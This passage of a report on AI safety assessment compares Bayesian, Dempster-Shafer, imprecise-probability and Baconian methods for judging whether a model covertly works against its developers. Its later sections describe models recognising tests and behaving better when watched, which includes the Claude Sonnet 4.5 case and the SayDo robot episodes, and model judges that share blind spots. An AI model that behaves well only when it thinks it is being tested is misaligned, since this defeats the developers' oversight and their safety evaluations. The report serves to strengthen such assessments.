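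People may make these choices without reasoning with sets of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having rigged it, and cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than usually thought. The preference for known odds also disappears when someone must make both choices together, because bets I and IV together pay $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III. The urn example does show that evidence can fix one probability exactly and leave another largely undetermined. A Bayesian who assumes that black and yellow are equally likely gives both red and black a probability of 1/3, although only the figure for red comes from a count.

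### Dilation, when learning something widens the range

Sometimes an assessor knows in advance that a piece of information will widen the range, whatever it turns out to be. This effect is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

In Walley's example of two coin tosses, learning the result of the first turns a precise probability for the second into a range. Let c be the probability that the second toss matches the first, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 0.5 whatever c is, because the first toss is fair. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second becomes c. If it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − c. Either way, it now ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who would have paid up to 50p for a ticket worth £1 if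 the second toss lands heads will now pay nothing for it.

This looks like a defect. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A person offered the ticket for 40p would buy it before the first toss but not after seeing the result, so they might prefer not to look. The philosopher Roger White adds that anyone who knows their probability will soon range from 0 to 1, whatever they learn, should already hold that range.

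A first head and a first tail lead to different states of belief with the same range of probabilities. White's argument treats these states as identical. The distribution with c = 0.9 gives a second head a probability of 0.9 after a first head and 0.1 after a first tail. These average 0.5, so this distribution is consistent over time, as is every other one in the set. If c is close to 0 or 1, the first toss is strong evidence about the second, but the person does not know whether a first head makes a second head more or less likely.

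Using a single probability hides the problem. A Bayesian who sets c at 0.5 will still give the second toss a 0.5 chance of heads after seeing the first. With c at 0.6, that chance would become 0.6 or 0.4, depending on how the first toss landed. Setting c at 0.5 therefore treats the first toss as irrelevant, which is a precise claim about how the tosses are connected, and the Bayesian has no evidence for it. If they knew the tosses were independent, c would be exactly 0.5 and there would be no dilation.

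Dilation therefore seems to represent unknown dependence correctly, though it remains awkward for decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result about free information can be only partly rescued. The practical response is to investigate the dependence. Suppose researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears in half of all models, and they know it is related to covert aims but not whether it signals that such aims are present or absent. Checking a new model for the pattern could turn a precise 0.5 for S into a range from 0 to 1, whether or not the model had the pattern. The researchers should keep the finding and look for the pattern in models whose aims they already know.

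### Whether the ends are as arbitrary as a point

If 0.5 is too precise a prior for S, then 0.3 and 0.7 seem too precise as the ends of a range. An assessor has no better reason to choose 0.3 than 0.29. They could use a range for each end, but those ranges would have ends too. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that this regress should stop at the beginning, with a single probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A model of the tides must include the Moon's gravity but can ignore that of Venus. Likewise, a set of probabilities can represent suspended judgement, which a single number cannot, but a set of such sets might add little of use.

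The exact ends of the prior range can still matter. If the assessor widened the prior from 0.3–0.7 to 0.25–0.75, the range for S would go from 0.46–0.94 to about 0.40–0.95, with the upper end slightly above 0.95. If a developer required a probability of at least 0.95 for release, the first range would rule out release but the second would not.

A better reply to the objection is that evidence sometimes fixes the ends of the range. In Ellsberg's urn, the upper probability of black is 2/3 because 60 of the 90 balls are not red. In this report's running example, the pass rates fix the upper limit of r at 0.2. Evidence does not fix the limits on the prior, so the objection applies fully to them. An assessor can state which ends come from evidence and which were chosen, and publish the result for more than one range of priors.

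Ranges are harder to check against outcomes than single probabilities. A strictly proper scoring rule for single probabilities gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Seidenfeld and two colleagues proved in 2012 that no rule with a single numerical score can do this for ranges. Researchers have proposed weaker rules, but a developer that published a range with every release would not yet have an agreed way to show that its ranges were good.

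## Baconian confidence, which counts the doubts removed

A developer can also describe its confidence in a claim by listing the reasons to doubt the claim and showing which it has removed, without estimating a probability or a range. Baconian confidence is a grade based on how far this list has shrunk. The name comes from Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that counting favourable cases is a poor way to establish a general rule, and who wanted investigators to look for circumstances in which the rule might fail.

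### Cohen's ranked tests

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this idea into a formal system, notably in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Graydon's *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) explains it with one of Cohen's examples, Karl von Frisch's research on bees. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether they came back to it. But the bees could have been following the shape or smell of the food, and repeating the same trial would not have ruled that out, so he varied the shape and smell too.

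In Cohen's system, each field of research has its own list of circumstances that can make a hypothesis fail, with the most important first. The first test varies the first circumstance, and each later test varies one more along with all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has support of grade i out of n. Repeating a test can't raise the grade, because it varies no new circumstances, but it can lower the grade by exposing a mistake in the original result.

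Grades are ranks, like finishing places in a race. Grade 4 is better than grade 3, but the gap between them may be larger or smaller than the gap between grades 1 and 2, so Cohen held that adding grades makes no sense. He also thought that grades from different fields were not comparable, except for the grades of no support and full support.

Cohen's rules for combining claims differ from those of probability, as Levi (2008) explains in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, a memoir.

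| | Ordinary probability | Cohen's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims together | P(X) × P(Y given X) | the lower of the two grades |
| A claim and its denial | add up to 1 | at most one is above zero |
| No evidence either way | depends on the prior | both are zero |

If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is 0.35, but if each has a Baconian grade of 4 out of 5, their conjunction also has grade 4. Cohen thought this way of treating conjunctions was closer to how courts reason. *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* (2022) discusses six paradoxes that he found in applying ordinary probability to trials. In one, a plaintiff must prove two independent points on the balance of probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.7, the plaintiff has proved both, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49.

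The rule for denials deals with a puzzle about lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability above 0.99 must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, which is false. In Cohen's system, "this ticket will lose" and "this ticket will win" both have grade zero, because nobody has evidence about that particular ticket. Similarly, a developer who knew that 99 of the last 100 models were safe could give the next one a high probability of safety without having removed any reason to doubt it.

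The rule for conjunctions is harder to apply to a safety case. It requires comparable grades, but a safety case joins claims about software, people and procedures, and each kind of claim has its own list of tests. The rule also implies that a long argument is as strong as its weakest step, however many weak steps there are. David Schum, who extended Cohen's work to chains of reasoning, added that unanswered questions accumulate along the chain. In Graydon's account of Schum's example, a court must ask whether a witness believes her own testimony, whether her belief matches what she saw, and whether she saw accurately. Schum counted the questions left open at all three steps, but still insisted that the grades were only ranks.

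### Defeaters in a safety argument

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, adapted these ideas to safety cases. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), they tell assessors to list an argument's defeaters, remove as many as they can, and report that they have removed i of n. The method later became known as eliminative argumentation. Goodenough's 2015 slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, use "confidence" to mean "absence of doubt".

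They distinguish three kinds of defeater, illustrated with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, e.g. Harry has renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, e.g. Harry was born in London, in which case the argument fails but he may still be British. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from evidence to claim. For example, if Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, his birth there would not have made him British, though he could have become a citizen another way.

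The main example is a program made up of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so blatant that every run of the block would reveal it. Each block has one rebutting defeater, and a single test removes three of these by running three of the blocks without failure. A short proof removes the one undercutting defeater. All three undermining defeaters remain: the method of judging the test result may be wrong, the test may have used an old version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. Four of the eight defeaters have been removed, so the grade is 4 of 8.

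Goodenough and colleagues contrast this grade with a probability. If each block has one chance in 1,000 of containing a blatant error, the program is 99.6 per cent likely to be free of such errors before the test and 99.9 per cent likely afterwards. Judged by the probability, the test seems to have achieved almost nothing, but the number of rebutting defeaters removed rises from 0 of 4 to 3 of 4. The grade better describes what the test did, though someone deciding whether to run the program would still want to know how likely it is to be free of blatant errors.

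A removed doubt can return, because the evidence that removed it may itself be open to doubt. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) gives the example of a medical device whose users might misread its keypad. An expert review finds no ambiguous markings, which removes one doubt, but the doubt returns if the experts reviewed an old design. The assessors therefore replace the original doubt with more specific doubts about the review, and count only the most specific ones. This could continue indefinitely, so in practice Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt seems credible.

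### Six doubts about the common example

In the common example, an assessor might list six doubts about S, the claim that the deployed model does not covertly work against its developers.

| Doubt | Kind | Evidence that could remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misconduct is too rare for the sample to show | undercutting | many more tests | removed |
| 2. The model recognises tests | undercutting | tests that it cannot tell from real use | open |
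| 3. The auditing model shares its blind spots | undermining | planted misconduct that the auditor catches | open |
| 4. The scenarios are unlike deployment | undercutting | scenarios taken from real use | removed |
| 5. The alarm is real | rebutting | a confirmed innocent explanation | open |
| 6. Behaviour changes after release | undercutting | none before release | open |

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. A model that misbehaved in one test in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, and the developer decides this is enough to remove the first doubt. The developer also rebuilds the scenarios from records of pilot use, which removes the fourth. The grade is now 2 of 6.

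Another 30,000 clean tests would leave Baconian confidence at 2 of 6. Goodenough and colleagues hold that once evidence has removed a defeater, more of the same evidence adds nothing. The doubt raised by the alarm therefore remains however many tests the model passes, because none of them shows why the probe went off. This is an advantage over adding up observations in subjective logic, where enough clean tests almost erased the alarm's effect.

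The first doubt could easily return. If the developer found that the model recognised the tests, the 3,000 clean results would no longer show that misconduct was rare, and the grade would fall to 1 of 6. A strict assessor would keep the first doubt open until the developer had removed the second.

No test before release can remove the sixth doubt. When a defeater cannot be removed, Goodenough and colleagues recommend changing either the system or the claim. A manufacturer whose product sometimes fails in the cold can redesign it, or claim only that it works above freezing. The developer could similarly limit S to the model as released, before any further training. That would exclude changes caused by retraining, but the model might still behave differently after release in situations that were new to it.

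The grade also doesn't distinguish a probe that raised an alarm from one that was never run. If the developer had never run the probe, the fifth doubt would have been that the model's internal activity might reveal covert aims, and that doubt would also have been open. The developer could report 2 of 6 in either case, so a reader would need the list of doubts to tell which one applied.

### Objections to counting

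The count depends on how finely the assessor divides the doubts. The assessor could split the fourth doubt into three, about whether the tests have realistic tasks, tools and users. If the new scenarios remove all three, the grade changes from 2 of 6 to 4 of 8, although the evidence is the same.

Goodenough and colleagues raise this problem. Their program has two possible paths through its four blocks, and the test followed one. Counting paths gives 1 of 2, while counting blocks gives 3 of 4. They reply that the grades are not comparable and that what matters is how many doubts remain, which is one in both cases. In the common example, four doubts remain before and after the split. But the number stays the same only when the assessor splits a doubt that has already been removed. Splitting test recognition into recognition of the behavioural tests and recognition of the audit would leave five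 open doubts instead of four.

Treating the counts as data makes the problem worse. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to convert them into a beta distribution, with removed doubts as successes and remaining doubts as failures. The mean is 0.33 for 2 of 6 doubts removed and 0.5 for 4 of 8, so an editorial decision about one doubt would raise the mean by half.

Doubts also differ in importance. Graydon gives the example of a test report with two defeaters: the engineers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory fault may have altered the report while someone was typing it. The second is possible but absurdly unlikely. Removing either doubt would give the same grade, 1 of 2.

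Goodenough and colleagues answered in later papers that developers would not pad a list with trivial doubts, just as they would not list trivial hazards. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently, and that nobody has shown that defeaters are usually similar enough in importance for these differences not to matter.

The common example supports Graydon, even though none of its six doubts is trivial. In the Bayesian network with test recognition, any number of further clean tests would raise S only from 0.72 to 0.73, whereas showing that the model could not recognise tests would raise it to 0.97. Yet removing either the first doubt or the second adds one to the grade.

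Cohen's original system avoids this mistake because it puts the tests in order. If test recognition came first on the list, a model that had not passed that test would have grade zero, whatever else the developer had ruled out. The developer could still investigate the doubts in any order, but could not make up for an important gap by filling minor ones. Graydon points out that eliminative argumentation drops the ordering, and recommends that its proponents stop calling the count "Baconian probability". Ordering also has a drawback, since safety engineers may have no evidence about which of two doubts matters more.

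Most seriously, the count omits doubts that nobody has listed. An assessor who had never thought of test recognition would report 2 of 5, which looks better than 2 of 6. Even n of n means only that no known doubt remains. Goodenough and colleagues reply that every safety case is open to revision when someone discovers something new, and that their method merely makes this explicit. They also treat the incompleteness of a list as an undercutting defeater. In the keypad example, one doubt is that the designers have not identified every relevant design error.

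Any list of doubts can sensibly include the doubt that the list is incomplete, but removing that entry requires evidence about how thoroughly people searched. Independent reviewers could provide some by drawing up their own lists before seeing the developer's. If they kept finding new doubts, the developer would have good reason to leave the entry open.

Given these problems, a developer should publish the list of doubts and use the count to direct readers to it. Goodenough and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the total number of doubts is "not so interesting", and that recording the remaining ones helps people decide which deserve more work.

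### Defeaters first, probability second

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires assessors to resolve every defeater, or justify leaving it, before they calculate a probability for the main claim. It does not convert the defeaters into a grade.

Assessors first check whether the argument is sound. Each step must be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim they support must be true. An argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each listed hazard therefore also needs a claim that the list is complete. Reviewers can then challenge that claim directly.

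Anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach a defeater to it. The affected claim then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. If the defeater turns out to be correct, the developers must change the argument and perhaps the system. If it seems to be a false alarm, they can refute it with a second-level defeater, which gives a reason to reject the first. In the common example, this might be evidence that the probe also goes off when harmless models merely discuss deception. The refuted defeater stays on record so later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

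Developers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but only if they can show that the risk is small, given both the chance that they are wrong and the worst that could then happen. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the number of such doubts as well as their severity, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

Unlike the i-of-n grade, this procedure distinguishes a doubt that nobody has examined from one that an investigation has confirmed. Both leave the claim unsupported, but the first calls for more investigation and the second for a change to the argument. Assurance 2.0 can also accommodate eliminative argumentation, in which the assessor attaches the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim that it is safe, then tries to refute the defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of this method on the system that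 protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

Probability has a smaller role in the first stage. Assessors must judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures for this. One is the logarithm of the ratio between the claim's probability after the evidence and its probability before. If the evidence raises an expert's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". Another is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Assessors can use rough verbal grades instead of exact numbers.

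Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the main claim only when the argument is sound. This order matters because a high probability, such as the simplest Bayesian network's 0.87 for S, can't make up for a missing step. They use the calculation mainly to compare stronger and weaker versions of an argument, for instance to see what a developer would lose by testing less. They have since replaced the formulas they first proposed for it.

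Under Assurance 2.0, the developer could not yet assign any probability to S, because four defeaters remain open. Accepting the alarm as a residual doubt would be hard to justify when the worst outcome is a model working against its developers undetected.

This may be too much to ask of AI developers now. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems such as aircraft controls, and they expect a safety case to rest on near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so a strict assessor might never reach the second stage. A developer that has to estimate a probability anyway can at least state which open doubts the calculation ignores. For example, the figure of 0.72 for S accounts for test recognition and the alarm, but not for the possibility that the model's behaviour will change after release.

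## When the evidence conflicts

In the common example, the behavioural tests (A) and the audit (B) support S, the claim that the model does not covertly work against its developers, while the probe's alarm (C) counts against it. A developer could combine the evidence with a formula and accept the result, report the disagreement as part of the uncertainty, or refuse to combine the evidence until someone finds out which source is wrong.

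*Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis* (Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter, 2017) treats conflict as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside randomness, incompleteness and imprecision. It classes conflict as epistemic because conflict reflects a lack of knowledge. It also names Dempster–Shafer theory as the framework best suited to conflict, although the best-known objection to that theory is to how it handles conflict.

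### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the objection in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. Sentz and Ferson (2002) retell his example in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. Two doctors examine the same patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights.

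| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, contradiction | 0.0099, contradiction |
| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, contradiction | 0.0001, tumour |

The contradictions add up to 0.9999. The rule discards them and divides what is left by 0.0001, so belief in the tumour is 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. This makes the tumour certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

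Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion no weight and left none uncommitted, which amounts to calling concussion impossible. The second doctor likewise ruled out meningitis. If both are right about what they exclude, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, however unlikely it seemed at first. People who find this conclusion absurd presumably doubt that either doctor could be so sure.

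The effect of small changes to the inputs supports this defence. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the favoured disease to the one they had excluded, the tumour's share drops from 1 to 0.005, and meningitis and concussion get almost 0.50 each.

A related defence is that Dempster's rule assumes reliable sources, and the two doctors can't both be reliable. If the assessor allows a 1 per cent chance that each opinion is worthless, and so leaves 1 per cent of each uncommitted, belief in the tumour falls to 0.015.

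Bayes' rule has the same problem. If we treat the doctors' numbers as likelihoods and start with equal priors, meningitis and concussion are each multiplied by zero, and the tumour again ends up certain. Zadeh's example is therefore a poor reason to prefer Bayesian networks to Dempster–Shafer theory.

The R package dst's *Zadeh Example*, which builds on Rolf Haenni's 2005 defence of Dempster's rule, instead assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one of them diagnosed the disease the patient has. The rule then gives a belief of 0.98 in "meningitis or concussion" and a plausibility of only 0.02 for the tumour.

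Critics of Dempster's rule remain unconvinced. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to reproduce Zadeh's example, and they report that its output contradicts the rule. But a circuit can only show how one physical process combines two signals, so it doesn't settle how to combine two diagnoses, which depends on what the doctors meant by their numbers.

The defences seem right about the mathematics, but they don't remove the practical danger. People do enter zeros when they mean "very unlikely", and a final belief of 1 doesn't show that the rule discarded 99.99 per cent of the weight.

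### Other rules and their costs

Other rules put the conflicting weight somewhere else. The table applies five of them to Zadeh's tumour and to S.

| Rule | Treatment of conflicting weight | Tumour: belief, plausibility | S: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discarded, and the rest rescaled | 1, 1 | 0.86, 0.92 |
| Yager | added to ignorance | 0.0001, 1 | 0.38, 0.96 |
| Dubois and Prade | given to "one or other of the rival claims" | 0.0001, 0.02 | 0.38, 0.96 |
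| Smets | kept as a separate quantity | 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.38, 0.40 |
| Averaging | none arises | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.80 |

In the common example, the conflicting weight is 0.564. Ron Yager's rule adds it to the 0.024 that was already uncommitted, so 0.588 of the weight supports neither S nor its denial. Sentz and Ferson call this approach "epistemologically honest" because it does not rescale the evidence. It can still give odd results, as with the two doctors, who agreed on 0.01 for the tumour. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 1.

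Yager's rule also makes conflict look like ignorance. A single, rather uninformative test could produce the same belief of 0.38 and plausibility of 0.96, so a reader could not tell from these values that they came from three substantial findings.

The order of combination matters too. If an assessor applies Yager's rule to A and B and then adds C, belief in S is 0.38. If C comes earlier, belief is 0.71, because the rule turns the first conflict into ignorance, and the next favourable finding can turn some of that ignorance into belief in S. Yager's remedy is to keep the raw products until all the sources have been combined and only then move the conflict to ignorance, which gives 0.38 in every order.

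Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule is more selective. When one doctor reports meningitis and the other concussion, it gives the product to "meningitis or concussion" instead of to all three diseases. In Zadeh's example, this matches the R package's result. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that the rule needs a lot of memory because it must track each partial conflict. In the common example, the rule gives the same result as Yager's because "S or not-S" covers every possibility.

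Smets leaves the 0.564 on the empty set and allows it to mean that the truth is missing from the list of possibilities. That is sensible for the doctors, since the patient may have a fourth disease. But S and not-S cover every possibility, so here the 0.564 can only mean that at least one source has misled the assessor. Smets's method also rescales the weights when someone has to make a decision. This gives the decision-maker a probability of 0.89 for S, the same as after Dempster's rule, and that figure no longer shows the conflict.

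Averaging the masses before combining them avoids extreme results, but agreement between sources no longer strengthens a claim. The average belief from A and B alone is 0.75, less than A's 0.80. An assessor can restore some of this strengthening by using Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself, once for each additional source. With A, B and C, this gives S a belief of 0.80 and a plausibility of 0.84, a narrow range that gives little sign that the sources disagree.

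The last option is to discount unreliable sources before combining them, by moving part of their weight to ignorance. This can make the results almost the same whichever rule is used. Suppose Lohn's two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe and leave nothing uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives catastrophe a plausibility of 0.042, while Yager's gives 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own figure. If the analyst treats each expert as only 30 per cent reliable, the plausibility is 0.58 under Dempster's rule and 0.59 under Yager's. The drawback is that about half the weight is now uncommitted.

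Discounting also requires someone to decide which source to trust less. In the common example, halving the weight of the alarm raises belief in S from 0.86 to 0.92 under Dempster's rule, while halving the weights of the tests and the audit instead lowers it to 0.38.

When there is no record of a source's reliability, Martin proposes estimating it from the conflict, so that a source counts for less the more it disagrees with the others. This would usually penalise the probe, which is outnumbered two to one. But Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, point out that a source may disagree with the majority either because it is faulty or because it has information the others lack. In their example, an obstacle hides a target from several sensors, while one in a different position sees it clearly. The probe could be like that sensor, and because A and B both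 observe behaviour, their agreement may be little more evidence than either would provide alone.

### Conflict as an alarm

Smets thought that the weight on the empty set could warn assessors that something had gone wrong. Lefèvre and Elouedi support this use but show that the warning becomes less reliable as sources accumulate. Suppose ten sources each give S a weight of 0.8 and its denial 0.1, with 0.1 uncommitted. They agree completely, yet the weight on the empty set is 0.65, more than in the common example. This happens because each source gives some weight to both S and its denial, and repeated multiplication moves most of the total to the empty set.

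Lefèvre and Elouedi therefore measure how far apart the sources are. Their rule redistributes the conflict like Dempster's when two sources are alike and keeps it when they are opposed. The conflict of 0.564 in the common example doesn't need this correction, because no source there supports both S and its denial. All of it comes from disagreement between the probe and the other two sources.

There is no agreed way to measure conflict. Martin requires, among other things, that a source never conflict with itself. He multiplies the distance between two sources by a factor that depends on whether the claims supported by one fall within those supported by the other, and he gives a strict and a looser version of this factor. Under the looser version, the conflict between the behavioural tests and the probe is exactly zero, because each leaves some weight on "S or not-S", which contains every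 claim the other supports. That makes the looser version unsuitable for warning a developer about this kind of conflict.

Sentz and Ferson base the choice of rule on how much the evidence conflicts and whether the conflict matters to the task. If two sensors cover mostly different areas and the operator only wants to rank the targets, the sensors' disagreement may be irrelevant, and Dempster's rule is fine. If Yager's rule leaves a great deal of ignorance, they suggest asking whether to combine the evidence at all.

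That question applies to the common example, where the conflict is directly relevant to S and Yager's rule leaves more than half the weight uncommitted. In the simplest Bayesian network, the probability of S would be 0.94 without the alarm and 0.29 without the tests and audit. Finding out why the probe went off is therefore much more useful than choosing the best rule for combining the alarm with the other evidence.

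### What the other methods show

Sources that agree weakly can give the same probability as sources that disagree strongly. Suppose two findings favour S with likelihood ratios of 1.6 and 1.25. Their product is 2, so with an even prior the probability of S is 0.67. Now suppose one finding favours S by 100 to 1 and another opposes it by 50 to 1. The product is again 2 and the probability again 0.67. If the first finding turned out to be worthless, the probability of S would fall only to 0.56 in the first case but to 0.02 in the second.

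A Bayesian network contains the information needed to detect a clash between findings. In the simplest network for the common example, the probability of a clean test is 0.60, of a clean audit 0.65 and of an alarm 0.70. If these results were independent, all three would occur together with probability 0.27. The network gives the combination a probability of 0.23, so the findings fit together slightly worse than independent ones would. Had there been no alarm, the probability would have been 0.12 under independence and 0.30 in the network, a sign of strong agreement. An assessor can publish this comparison and each finding's likelihood ratio beside the final probability.

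Subjective logic shows more in its ordinary output, since the fused opinion (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) includes some disbelief, but it does not show whether the sources contradicted one another. Fusing three identical opinions of (0.58, 0.14, 0.28), each from a source with mixed findings, would give the same result as fusing A, B and C, where two sources are entirely favourable and one is entirely unfavourable. The conflict among A, B and C is a much better reason to suspect a fault. The assessor can preserve this difference only by publishing the individual opinions that were fused.

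With imprecise probabilities, the range of 0.46 to 0.94 doesn't show the conflict either, because agreeing evidence of moderate strength could produce the same range. It helps to calculate a separate range for each side. With the same prior of 0.3 to 0.7, the tests and audit alone put S between 0.68 and 0.97, while the alarm alone puts it between 0.15 and 0.48. These ranges don't overlap, so even an assessor with a vague prior can see that the sources conflict.

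Baconian confidence does not combine the two sides, so the alarm stays on the list as an open doubt. The grade of 2 of 6 hides the conflict just as a single probability would, but the list records the conflict and what evidence could resolve it.

| Method | Result for S | What the result alone shows of the clash | Record the assessor can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.87, or 0.72 with test recognition | nothing | likelihood ratios, and how well the findings fit together |
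| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.86 to 0.92 | a plausibility slightly below 1 | the discarded weight of 0.564 |
| Subjective logic | (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) | disbelief of 0.17 | each source's opinion before fusion |
| Imprecise probabilities | 0.46 to 0.94 | nothing | a separate range for each side |
| Baconian confidence | 2 of 6 | nothing | the open doubt and what could remove it |

All five methods can therefore keep a useful record of the conflict, but three leave it out of their main result. Subjective logic shows it there as disbelief, and Dempster–Shafer theory shows a faint trace of it. Only the Baconian list also shows the developer what to do about the conflict.

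### A clash over Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced a similar clash when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model did better than its predecessors on behavioural tests, which suggested that it was better aligned, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. This suggested that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests.

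Anthropic settled the matter by judgement rather than calculation. In the system card, it maintained that alignment had improved substantially, citing its staff's experience using the model and other evidence from the model's internals. It also called the need for more realistic tests urgent, and released the model.

The internal study disagreed with the tests and offered an explanation of why they might mislead. A rule that discounted whichever source disagreed with the majority would have given less weight to the only study that could reveal the problem. In Baconian terms, Anthropic confirmed a doubt about its tests, judged the remaining evidence strong enough to release the model anyway, and left better tests for later.

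## When sources share a cause of error

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, which cast doubt on many of Anthropic's favourable findings at once. A developer who treats such findings as independent will be overconfident, and the error grows with each finding. Suppose ten auditing models each pass 30 per cent of unsafe models. If their errors are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten audits about six times in a million, and ten clean audits raise S from 0.5 to 0.99999. If they all miss the same unsafe models, an unsafe model passes all ten 30 per cent of the time, and S rises only to 0.77, the same as after one audit.

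Since 2025, researchers have studied two causes of shared failure that matter for the common example. Models recognise when they are being tested, which could affect both the behavioural tests (A) and the audit (B). Model judges also repeat one another's mistakes.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000, taken from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test or real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

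*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in that design. Needham and colleagues chose their questions to suit GPT-4.1, and the same questions brought out less of the ability in some other models. The scores also depended partly on which model had written the real-use transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* therefore used up to five questions chosen for each model and 746 newer transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

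These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how well the model recognises tests unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Nobody has checked whether it does. This is a serious gap for S, because a model that worked covertly against its developers might well hide its ability to recognise tests.

There is also evidence that more recent models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In Bayesian terms, Apollo put the likelihood ratio of its own clean results close to 1. In a later update to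 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the weaker claim that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always verbalize its awareness of tests.

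Models' recognition that they are being tested makes tests fail together only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave simulated hazardous tasks to models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. Part of this gap may arise because blatantly dangerous tasks prompt both suspicion and refusal. Recognition can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In one episode, a model decided that it was in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, but then guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid and poured it.

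A gap of 15 percentage points would produce a correlation below 0.03 between the results of two tests, even if a model that recognised one test always recognised the other. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means that the results always match. The Bayesian network with test recognition implies a much higher correlation of 0.54 between A and B among unsafe models, because it assumes that an unsafe model which recognises tests passes all of them. The models in *SayDo* had no known covert aims and so had little reason to fake good behaviour. The network's assumption may be right for a model that does have such aims, but these results can't confirm it.

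### Model judges that repeat one another's mistakes

In the common example, a model performs the audit. Developers also use models to grade behavioural tests, since nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts. If the grader and the auditor overlook the same things, A and B share a cause of error even when the model under test does not recognise that it is being tested.

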